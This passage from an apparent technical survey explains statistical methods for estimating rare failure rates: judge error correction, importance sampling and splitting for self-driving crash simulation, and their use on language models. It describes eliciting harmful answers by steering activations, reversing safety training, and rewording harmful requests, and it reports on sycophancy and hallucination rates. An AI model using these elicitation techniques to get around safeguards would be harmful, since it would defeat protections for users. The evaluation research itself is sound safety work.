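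Reusing a judge's error rates from another model is risky. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of an old model's good outputs and 0.11% of a new model's, reusing the old rate would make two equally safe models appear to differ by a factor of two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a similar failure on biology questions, where shared error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. For one judge, s − e was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Because the formula divides by s − e, a small mismatch can cause a large error when the judge is weak.

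Adding judges helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the design effect to a panel of nine models and found that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model provided as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on the main test set.

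### Checking every flag and some of the rest

A two-phase design uses the judge to decide which outputs people should check. People review every flagged output and a random share, π, of the others. If they confirm A failures among the flags and find B in the random check, the estimated rate for N outputs is

(A + B/π)/N.

Each failure found in the random check counts as 1/π failures because it also represents unflagged outputs that nobody checked. The tester no longer needs to know s or e, because people remove the false flags and the random check provides an estimate of how many failures the judge missed.

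In the example, people would check all 1,090 flags and find 90 failures. If they also checked 1% of the other outputs, or about 10,000, they would usually find none of the ten failures that the judge missed, and would estimate a rate of 90 per million. About one time in ten, they would find one and estimate 190 per million. The estimates average out to the true rate of 100 per million, with a relative error of 33%. Labelling outputs at random would take about 92,000 human labels to reach the same precision, compared with 11,000 here.

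The upper bound improves less, because even if nobody finds a failure among the 10,000 unflagged outputs, the judge could still have missed up to 300 failures per million. Cutting that to 30 would take 100,000 human checks. If the judge gives scores, the tester can do better by checking a larger share of the outputs the judge almost flagged. Neyman's rule applies here too, but the tester still has to check some of the outputs it scored as safest, because those scores may be wrong.

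The weights have to reflect how the outputs were selected for labelling. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) describes a study in which people labelled equal numbers of images at each level of a judge's score. When the scores were not weighted by their true frequencies, the judge's measured bias was off by more than 0.38 points for one group of images.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in that study, pairs of annotators gave the same label only 58% of the time on average. When each failure in the random check counts 100 times, a reviewer who wrongly labels one good output as a failure would add 100 per million to the estimate, which is as much as the true rate. A second reviewer could look at each failure found in the random check with little extra work, because there would be so few.

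## How do simulations count crashes too rare to wait for?

Stratified sampling helps when a tester can name the risky groups in advance. A driving simulator gives finer control, because the tester can set the position, speed and behaviour of every other car. Importance sampling uses that control to make dangerous situations common, then corrects the crash count for the change. A crash rate that would take millions of ordinary runs to measure may then take only a few thousand.

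### Weighting the crashes

Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in the conditions of use, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

p = Σ f(x) × I(x).

The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, the proposal distribution q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [f(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

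The right-hand side is the average of I(x) × f(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. So the tester runs n scenarios from q, adds up the weights f(x)/q(x) of those that end in a crash, and divides by n. On average the result equals the original rate, provided q can produce every crash that f can. Otherwise, the sum omits the crashes q cannot produce, and the estimate is too low on average.

Suppose one scenario in 1,000 is a hard cut-in, and the car crashes in 1% of those and never otherwise. The failure rate is then 10^-5, and plain sampling requires about 10 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the tester makes half of all runs hard cut-ins, these cut-ins are 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash is counted as 1/500 of a crash. About 20,000 runs, including around 100 crashes, then give the same precision.

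A better proposal would also favour the particular cut-ins that cause crashes. If 10% of runs crashed and every crash had the same weight, the number of runs needed would be

n = (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 900.

The ideal proposal draws only crashes, in proportion to how often they occur in the conditions of use:

q*(x) = f(x) × I(x)/p.

Every run would then crash with a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing p and every scenario that ends in a crash, but it is still useful as a target.

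### Two ways to approach the ideal

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal proposal in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable settings, runs a batch of scenarios, and keeps the most dangerous few per cent according to a safety score, such as the shortest time to collision. The tester adjusts the settings to fit those scenarios, weighting each by f/q, and draws the next batch from the new distribution. The method is named after the measure of distance between distributions that each adjustment reduces.

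For example, suppose the severity of a cut-in follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the car crashes when the severity exceeds 11.5, which happens once in 100,000 cut-ins. The tester keeps the worst 10% of each batch, or all the crashes once they make up more than 10% of the batch.

| Batch | Average severity in the proposal | Severity exceeded by the worst 10% | Share of runs that crash |
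|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 0.001% |
| Second | 3.3 | 7.6 | 3% |
| Third | 8.6 | 19.8 | 26% |
| Final | 12.5 | – | 40% |

With the final proposal, about 1,500 runs give a relative error of 10%. If all the crashes had equal weights, 150 runs would be enough, but the weights are uneven because the most severe crashes are much rarer in real traffic than those just above the threshold.

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, so the tester doesn't have to choose a family of distributions. For example, it treats a probability of 10^-5 as five steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester runs a batch of ordinary scenarios, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and notes the safety score that separates them from the rest. The tester then refills the batch with copies of the scenarios kept, making small random changes that leave each copy at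 least as dangerous as that score. After five rounds, the scenarios kept are crashes, and the estimated crash probability is 0.1^5, or 10^-5.

If the copies behaved like independent runs, 4,500 runs per round, or 22,500 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. A probability of 10^-10 would take ten rounds and about 90,000 runs, compared with a trillion runs of plain sampling. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) explains that the variance divided by the squared rate grows with log(1/p), rather than with 1/p as in plain sampling. But copies resemble their parents, so the method can only find the kinds of crash that its starting batch leads towards.

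### From single lane changes to whole traffic

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, simulated one situation, a human driver cutting in front of an automated car. (A different Zhao worked on the conservative Bayesian calculations.) Cars in a Michigan field study had recorded 403,581 lane changes. The researchers modeled the other car's speed, its distance and the time to collision from the 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing. The car under test was also a model, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo.

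Measuring this car's crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, would have taken 47 million miles of ordinary driving. The cross-entropy method needed about 4,000 simulated miles, roughly 12,000 times fewer. The reduction was about 2,800-fold for near misses and 19,000-fold for injuries.

Much of this gain came from skipping uneventful driving. For near misses, this accounts for a factor of about 170, because the Michigan cars met a lane change of the kind simulated only once every 7.6 miles, while each simulation covered about 70 metres. Importance sampling accounts for the other factor of 16, since it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364.

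In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested whole driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images and laser scans. The car shared a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five others controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. They counted a dangerous event whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many of these events as plain sampling.

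This gain is much smaller than the one for lane changes, partly because each scenario had about 500 adjustable quantities instead of three. Finding the proposal can also take more runs than it saves. In a test of a simpler system without a camera, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave a standard error of 8.9 per million on the rarest event, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 plain runs. But finding the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, and plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million. For the camera system, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the estimate for the rarest event from the final 50,000 runs had about a sixth of the variance of plain sampling.

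Norden and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to a commercial product, Comma AI's OpenPilot, which steers and controls speed on highways while a driver supervises. They estimated one failure every 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling would need. They also trained a generative model on the failures they found so they could sample more to study.

Weighting works less well for longer drives in heavier traffic, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every choice the tester altered. If altering each choice raises the average squared weight by 10%, altering 100 independent choices raises it nearly 14,000-fold, and a few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate.

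To count rare crashes, the simulation in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) alters as few of the nearby cars' manoeuvres as possible. Every second, it scores each manoeuvre that nearby cars could make by multiplying how often people make it by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. At a dangerous moment, it changes the behaviour of only the most critical car. For one test car, it altered about 6.5 of the 381 manoeuvres that nearby traffic made per mile, or 1.7%.

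The researchers tested two driving models on a simulated highway in 400-metre runs. Altering the tests reduced the number needed from 43.9 million to 87,400 for the first model (about 500-fold) and from 141 million to 23,200 for the second (about 6,000-fold). The second model crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests, but each crash had an average weight of only about 3.5 millionths. After weighting, its rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles.

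In 2023, Feng and others in the same Michigan group published a version called dense reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how often to introduce each hazard as the traffic changes. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Their open-source simulator of the same name uses it to create hazards such as sudden cut-ins and pedestrians who cross against a red light.

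Sun and colleagues tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated drives. They estimated 4.16 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver. They gave no confidence interval. Acceleration matters less at a rate this high, because plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 24,000 miles.

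### When the proposal misses a kind of crash

The error of an importance-sampling estimate is calculated from the spread of the weights in the sample. If the proposal almost never produces some kind of crash, the sample will probably contain no crashes of that kind, so the calculation will leave out their large weights.

Suppose a car has two faults, each causing five crashes per million runs, so the true rate is 10 per million. The proposal makes the first kind of crash happen in 10% of runs but the second in only one run in a million. After 900 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen about 90 crashes of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will be about 5 per million, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 6, and the tester won't be able to detect the error from the data.

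The estimates still average out to the correct 10 crashes per million across all testers, but almost every tester gets an answer that is too low. About one in 1,100 would see a crash of the second kind, which has a weight of 5, and would estimate more than 5,500 crashes per million. Reaching a true relative error of 10% with this proposal would take 25 million runs, more than with plain sampling.

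*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem on a mathematical test case with two failure regions and a known answer. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, using a proposal with a single peak, found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A proposal with two peaks did well, but the researchers already knew that two were needed. The longer account of this work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), stresses that standard diagnostic checks can fail to reveal the error.

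O'Kelly and colleagues' results may include a milder case. All four of their accelerated estimates for the camera system were lower than the plain ones. In the comparison with the largest gap, the accelerated estimate was 1.9 dangerous events per 10,000 runs and the plain estimate was 4.3, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons used overlapping events, and this one is the most extreme, so chance could still explain the results.

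One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution, f. If half of them come from f, no weight can exceed 2, and the method never needs more than twice as many runs as plain sampling. Feng and colleagues do something similar for each manoeuvre they alter. Their limit is looser because a single run can contain several altered manoeuvres, whose ratios multiply. This limits the weights, but it does not make a missed kind of crash easy to find. In the example with two faults, 450 of the 900 runs would come from ordinary traffic, and they would almost never include a crash of the second kind.

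A tester can also compare the rates that several methods give. If one rate is much higher than another, the method with the lower rate has probably missed some crashes. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the methods may have missed the same crashes.

### A provable upper bound

Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the crash rate, which does not require finding every kind of crash. The bound assumes that if a scenario causes a crash, making any of its disturbances more extreme also causes a crash, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity.

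Under this assumption, every safe run rules out crashes in a range of scenarios. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared from a distance of 20 metres, and the car under test stops safely. It should then be safe whenever the car ahead brakes more gently from at least that distance. The tester treats every scenario that no safe run has ruled out as a crash. The total probability of these scenarios is an upper bound on the true crash rate, so unexplored regions raise the bound instead of being left out of the estimate.

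The tester now knows the boundary of the larger set but still has to estimate the set's probability. A program finds the most likely scenario in each part of the set, and the proposal has a peak at each of these scenarios. With thousands of safe runs, the boundary is jagged and needs too many peaks. Arief and colleagues therefore replace it with a smoother one from a neural network, moved outwards until it covers every scenario not ruled out. In a car-following test, this cut the number of peaks from 5,644 to 42.

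That test simulated 60 seconds of driving behind a car that changed its acceleration at random every four seconds. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The new method gave upper and lower bounds, and the researchers estimate that it could take about 400 seconds of computing to check whether the crash rate was below 10^-8, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption, which may not hold. Emergency braking might respond to a violent cut-in but not to a slower one, which would make the milder scenario more dangerous. Arief and colleagues describe even their car-following test as only close to monotone, so the proof does not strictly cover it. The theory also assumes that the random disturbances follow a normal distribution, or one whose extremes are similarly rare. The final bound comes from a sample, so it still has a small chance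 of being too low.

### What the simulated rate refers to

All of these methods estimate the crash rate under f, the simulator's model of traffic. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between the simulator and real traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues state that the result is meaningful only if researchers can estimate f from real data.

Dangerous lane changes are the hardest to model accurately. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) warn that a single curve fitted to all recorded lane changes mostly reflects ordinary ones and can be badly wrong for dangerous ones. In the 2016 lane-change study, exponential and Pareto curves fitted the times to collision almost equally well, and the researchers chose the exponential because it was simpler.

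The choice of curve can change the estimated crash rate a great deal. In the cut-in example above, the exponential curve gives one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. A Pareto curve with the same average can give 26 while staying within three percentage points of the exponential curve at every severity. Running more simulations would not show which curve is right. Huang and colleagues fitted separate curves to different parts of the data, which helps if the data contain enough dangerous lane changes to fit.

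Simulations often do not count very rare crashes. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They modelled other drivers as people who pursue safety and speed imperfectly, and varied how much each driver cared about each goal. This can generate behaviour that the recordings lack, but how often that behaviour occurs then depends on the model of human decisions.

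Feng and colleagues used only recordings of driving on dry highways in daylight, at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second (about 45 to 90 miles per hour). Their crash rates therefore do not cover night, rain or city streets.

A simulated crash rate also depends on how the simulation handles sensors. Sun and colleagues gave Autoware's planner the true positions of all nearby road users and the true state of the traffic lights, so their rate leaves out every crash that begins with a camera missing a pedestrian. O'Kelly and colleagues included the camera, but a fault that appears only with real glare or a dirty lens would not show up in their rendered images.

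A simulated crash rate also depends on how the other drivers react. In one crash that Sun and colleagues describe, a car cut in and Autoware braked to a stop. Autoware then moved off slowly, and the car behind ran into it. If the simulated drivers are less attentive than real ones, the simulator will produce too many of these crashes, even if the software under test behaves as it would on the road.

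### Checking against real crashes

The strongest check would be to simulate a car whose crash rate on real roads is known and compare the two rates. None of the driving studies described here does this. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 km of traffic and found that its speeds and gaps closely matched their recordings. That supports their model of ordinary driving, but the model could still be wrong about how often violent cut-ins happen.

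Feng and colleagues also compared their first driving model to American drivers on real highways. The model crashed once per 513,000 simulated miles and the drivers once per 479,000 real miles, so Feng and colleagues concluded that the two were about equally safe. However, an error in the simulated traffic would affect only the model's crash rate. A fairer comparison would put both the automated car and a realistic human driver in the same simulator, where some of the error might cancel out.

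TeraSim sets how often its hazards occur so that the overall accident rate in its traffic matches real crash statistics. This should make the simulator more realistic, but it means the match is not independent evidence that the simulator is right. The overall rate could also be correct while the mix of hazards is wrong, which matters because an automated car may be much more sensitive to some hazards than human drivers are.

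At the simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, the 10 million miles that OpenPilot users had driven by 2019 would have included about 8,000 failures. Norden and colleagues, however, note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Drivers may have taken over in time, or the simulated traffic may have been too harsh, but the mileage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Waymo's driverless record would suit such a check better, at least for the more common kinds of crash. Checking death rates would require the real-world mileage that simulation is meant to replace.

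### Searching for crashes without measuring a rate

Many simulation tools look for crashes without estimating how often they occur. Worst-case methods look for the most challenging scenario, and falsification looks for any scenario that makes the car fail. Fuzzing makes small changes to existing test cases and runs them all.

These methods help find faults to repair but, like red-teaming, do not show which faults would cause the most crashes in real use. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification often returns exotic scenarios, which give engineers little guidance on what to fix first.

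Importance sampling can provide that guidance because f(x) measures how common each crash scenario is in the traffic model. A search can also supply the starting runs for an estimate. The first stage of Arief and colleagues' method, for example, accepts scenarios from any source if the simulator records whether each one ended in a crash.

An error in the traffic model f matters much less when searching for crashes than when estimating how often they happen. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when the model is wrong. An engineer can reproduce a crash found this way and fix its cause without knowing how often it would happen, but the estimated crash rate would still be wrong.

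## Can rare failures of language models be measured with fewer samples?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting also work on language models, but the tester must first choose what to treat as random. Some methods vary the prompt and estimate how often a model fails across a stated distribution. Others hold one prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability, which makes each prompt less work to measure but does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

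### Failures across inputs

The simplest case is estimating how often a language model produces a particular token, the short piece of text it outputs at each step. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests of estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. There were eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. For each kind, the researchers picked 256 tokens that the model produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method had enough computing for about 65,000 runs, so direct sampling would usually have found no instances of a given token.

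One form of importance sampling estimates how much each input token pushes the model towards the target output, then samples the tokens that push towards it more often, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that work together. In tests, the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to such combinations.

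A different approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of an output without needing to find any input that triggers it. For each of many ordinary inputs, it records the model's activations, the numbers inside the model just before it picks a token. It then splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than four billion combinations. The estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

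Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling depends on finding a triggering input, which may be impossible. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave like random numbers.

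These tests differ greatly from ordinary use. The input tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Also, a developer worried about a single token could block it.

Kim and colleagues used more natural inputs, the templated mathematics problems mentioned earlier, with about 100,000 problems per template. They asked each model the same question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. They found several clusters of failures, including GPT-OSS-20B's trouble with the fraction 2/7. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from problems with one particular value, which led it to convert cups to teaspoons needlessly. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

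One method uses the cross-entropy method to learn which values cause failures. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, with the largest saving on the template with 35 × 43.

The reduction in runs depends on almost all the failures being concentrated in a few problems. If 80% of failures came from a few problems and the other 20% were spread evenly over the rest, no choice of problems could reduce the number of runs by more than a factor of about five. Majority voting helps because it removes scattered mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. For Qwen on one template, the reduction rose from a factor of 3.7 with four answers per problem to a factor of 16 with sixteen.

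The method also has to find a failure before it can improve its proposal. If a model fails on one problem in 100,000, a first batch of 1,000 problems has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the proposal doesn't change. A car simulator can rank safe runs by how close they came to a crash, but a correct answer to a sum doesn't show how close the model came to getting it wrong. Kim and colleagues left out models and templates with too few failures to measure.

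Where the method works, it can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen would both score 99.9% on such a test, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often (on 0.061% of problems, compared with 0.025%).

### Scoring an estimate that may be zero

Comparing these methods requires a score for their errors, and the choice of score can change which method wins. ARC used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true rate divided by the estimate, the loss is

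r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Methods that search for triggering inputs often return zero, so the researchers adjusted all the estimates with a formula. They fitted its constants using the true rates, which a tester would not have in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It uses the score to compare ARC's methods with a new one that applies multilevel splitting to activations. The new method starts from typical activations and moves step by step towards those that would produce the target token.

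Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more, and it sometimes gave severe underestimates. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

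The better method therefore depends on the decision. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the failure rate, while a team with many suspected failures to investigate may prefer one that raises fewer false alarms. But a method that usually overestimates does not provide an upper confidence bound, because it can still underestimate the rate of the failure the developer is checking for.

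The true rates in this comparison were estimates from about four billion runs for each kind of input. A token with a rate of one in a billion would appear about four times, which gives a relative standard error of nearly 50%. Splitting in activation space can also count activations that no actual text would produce. The paper presents its method as a way to estimate risk rather than to certify safety.

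Uncertain reference rates also limit the evidence on jailbreaks in *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its method uses a model's internal representations to estimate how close an input is to causing a failure, then splits the rare event into more common steps. In tests where at least one in 1,000 cases was adversarial, its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates had an average margin of error of 27.9%, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%. Like the confidence sequences described earlier, the method also gives an upper limit that stays valid if the tester stops early.

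### Sampling from a less safe model

For a fixed prompt, the proposal distribution can be another language model. Angell and colleagues alter the target model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the harmful answers to estimate how often the unaltered model gives them.

For example, suppose the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time and is 2,000 times as likely as the target to give each harmful answer. The estimated elicitation probability is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

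Long answers cause the same problem as long simulated drives. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios at every token, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They can have the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the target model write the rest, so that the later tokens don't change the weight. They can also blend the two models' probabilities at each step, which limits how large the weight can get. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts and use them for the rest.

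The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). It reduced the number of answers needed by more for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

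The comparison covers only failures common enough for direct sampling to find, because the researchers excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 directly sampled answers was harmful. Even with ten harmful answers, the 95% interval for the direct estimate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the method's estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and the experiment cannot confirm them.

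An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may also be a poor guide to the failure rate for another wording. The researchers had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording.

### Copying promising partial answers

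Liu and colleagues sample only from the target model. Their weighted ensemble method resembles multilevel splitting, but it also keeps some of the unpromising answers.

Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each representing 1% of the total probability. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and two look as if they may turn toxic. The tester sorts them into these two groups and draws 50 copies from each. The harmless group still represents 98% of the probability, so each of its copies counts for 1.96%, while each copy in the other group counts for 0.04%. The model then continues all 100 copies, and the tester regroups them at the next checkpoint. If five copies from the second group fail and none from the first do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

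The estimate is right on average for any grouping, even a random one, because copying never changes a group's total probability. But the grouping affects how much the estimates vary. In one test, a model trained on children's stories produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 answers. Grouping first by the model's internal representations and later by a toxicity score required about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout required 2.6 times as many as direct sampling, and random grouping required more than five times as many.

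Halving the number of answers is a small saving for such a rare failure. Estimating its rate with a relative error of 10% would still take about four million answers, compared with eight million by direct sampling. One version's average estimate over 40 runs came within 1% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was larger than the rate. The 1% agreement was partly luck, because the reference rate was calculated from only about 13 failures in a million answers.

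On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble was more accurate than two proposal methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, as implemented in the same study. But the failure rates in the study's highlighted examples were between 0.25% and 3.8%. At the 2.6% rate for disinformation, direct sampling with the same 1,024 answers would have a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. The weighted ensemble's results varied by 0.52 percentage points, so it did not reduce the number of answers needed in that case.

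The clearest advantage of weighted ensemble is that testers can reuse its samples, as they can direct samples, if they later widen the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for the story model, the true failure rate rose from 4 to 29 per 100,000. Estimates from the old samples were about 60% too low with the proposal methods, which had concentrated on the original kind of failure. With weighted ensemble, grouping by internal representations kept the estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

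Dorman and colleagues search for rare answers by editing complete ones. Their method cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule favours answers with a more extreme score, and they later correct for this when estimating the rate. They used the method to estimate how often another small story model wrote text that was very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens as direct sampling, some 400 million, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could.

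Some of the hardest texts the search found were strange failures that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. No children's author would write this, but the model assigned the repetition a fairly high probability once it had started. The estimates for the rarest failures are rough, since doubling the length of the search could change them by nearly 100%. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, because a verdict of safe or unsafe gives the search little guidance.

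### Extrapolating between model versions

Developers often have an earlier version of a model, from before its last round of safety training, that fails more often. Logit-path extrapolation uses this earlier version to avoid having to sample the rare failures. It blends the two versions' next-token probabilities in several proportions and measures the failure rate of each blend. The logarithm of the rate often falls in a roughly straight line as the blend approaches the safer version, so the tester fits a line where failures are common and extends it to where they are rare.

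Reichherzer and colleagues also go beyond the earlier version. If M is the model before training and N the model after it, they reverse and exaggerate what the training changed:

log p_α(token) = log p_M(token) + α × [log p_M(token) − log p_N(token)] − constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values move further away from the training and usually produce more failures.

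In the test with secret tokens described earlier, they measured four settings of α between 3 and 4.5, using 4,096 rollouts. For both the original and the trained model, the fitted line gave an estimate within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct count and needed 87 times fewer rollouts. They admit that this was partly luck, because the line didn't fit the data at slightly higher settings.

Their own method needs only one setting. The failure rate P is the total probability of all failing answers, so its slope on a logarithmic scale is an average over those answers:

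slope of ln P = average of the slopes of ln p_α(answer), over the failing answers.

The tester can calculate the slope for each failing answer from token probabilities that the computer has already produced. A single batch therefore gives both a failure rate and the direction of the line. If P* is the rate at the chosen setting α*, and s is the slope, the estimate at any other setting is

P(α) = P* × e^(s(α − α*)).

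In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so if the slope were 1.6, it would fail 0.121 × e^(−8.8) of the time, or about 1.8 times in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.4. The ratio of the original model's failure rate to the trained model's is less sensitive to the slope because the two models are only one step apart. A slope of 1.6 implies that training reduced the failure rate by a factor of five, and a 10% error would change that factor by only 17%, if the line stays straight.

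The tester has to choose α carefully, because a low setting produces few failures, while at a high one the failure rate approaches 100% and the curve flattens. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable setting without a judge by measuring how far the altered model's answers have moved from the original's. They give no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. In one task, 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed, and extrapolating anyway would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71. They added the one-half limit after collecting the direct counts for that task, so the task is not an independent test of it.

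Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. On a shared set of targets, the single-batch method's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.1 for a line fitted to four batches with the same total number of labels. All 41 targets had at least five failures in the direct count, so the results do not show how well the method works on rarer failures. An error of a factor of three is also too large for many purposes. For example, a true rate of 2 in 100,000 could be estimated as 6 in 100,000, which might change a decision about release.

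### Failure forms that the altered model misses

Reweighting can correct for how often the altered model produces a failure, but only if that failure appears in the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on programming tasks where a model wrote whole functions. They compared extrapolation with reweighting the same batch, and checked how many of the target model's failing programs also appeared in the altered model's answers.

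| Task and model version | Direct count per 100,000 | Share of target's failures that the altered model reproduced | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted rate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File conversion, later version | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, latest version | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
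| Digital signature key, later version | 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Text pattern search, later version | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the direct rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. The interval was narrow because the altered model produced many failures, but they were different from the target model's failures. The same error occurred with the simulated car with two faults, where the proposal missed one kind of crash. A proposal chosen with a separate set of labelled rollouts gave a similar estimate, 1.6% of the direct rate.

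The second row shows the opposite error, an estimate 11 times the direct rate. A failure that was rare in the altered model happened to appear once and received a very large weight. Another tester would probably have missed it and got an estimate that was too low.

Extrapolation did better in these cases because it does not need the same failures to appear, only a trend that follows a straight line. But its accuracy is not guaranteed either. Its estimate was 12% of the direct rate for the latest file-conversion model and five times the direct rate for the earlier encryption model, where reweighting worked well.

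Making failures more common does not by itself make the estimates reliable. In another experiment with short pieces of code, Reichherzer and colleagues pushed the altered model three steps beyond the chosen setting. The typical reweighted estimate was still within a factor of 1.4, but one was 283 times too low. Almost all of that estimate had depended on a single answer, which the more heavily altered model did not happen to write.

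A tester needs a large direct sample to calculate the share of reproduced failures, which these methods are meant to avoid. A large gap between the extrapolated and reweighted rates is a useful warning, and it would have exposed the error in the first row. Comparing the two rates would have been less helpful for the latest file-conversion model, where both estimates were far too low.

### The judge and the access needed

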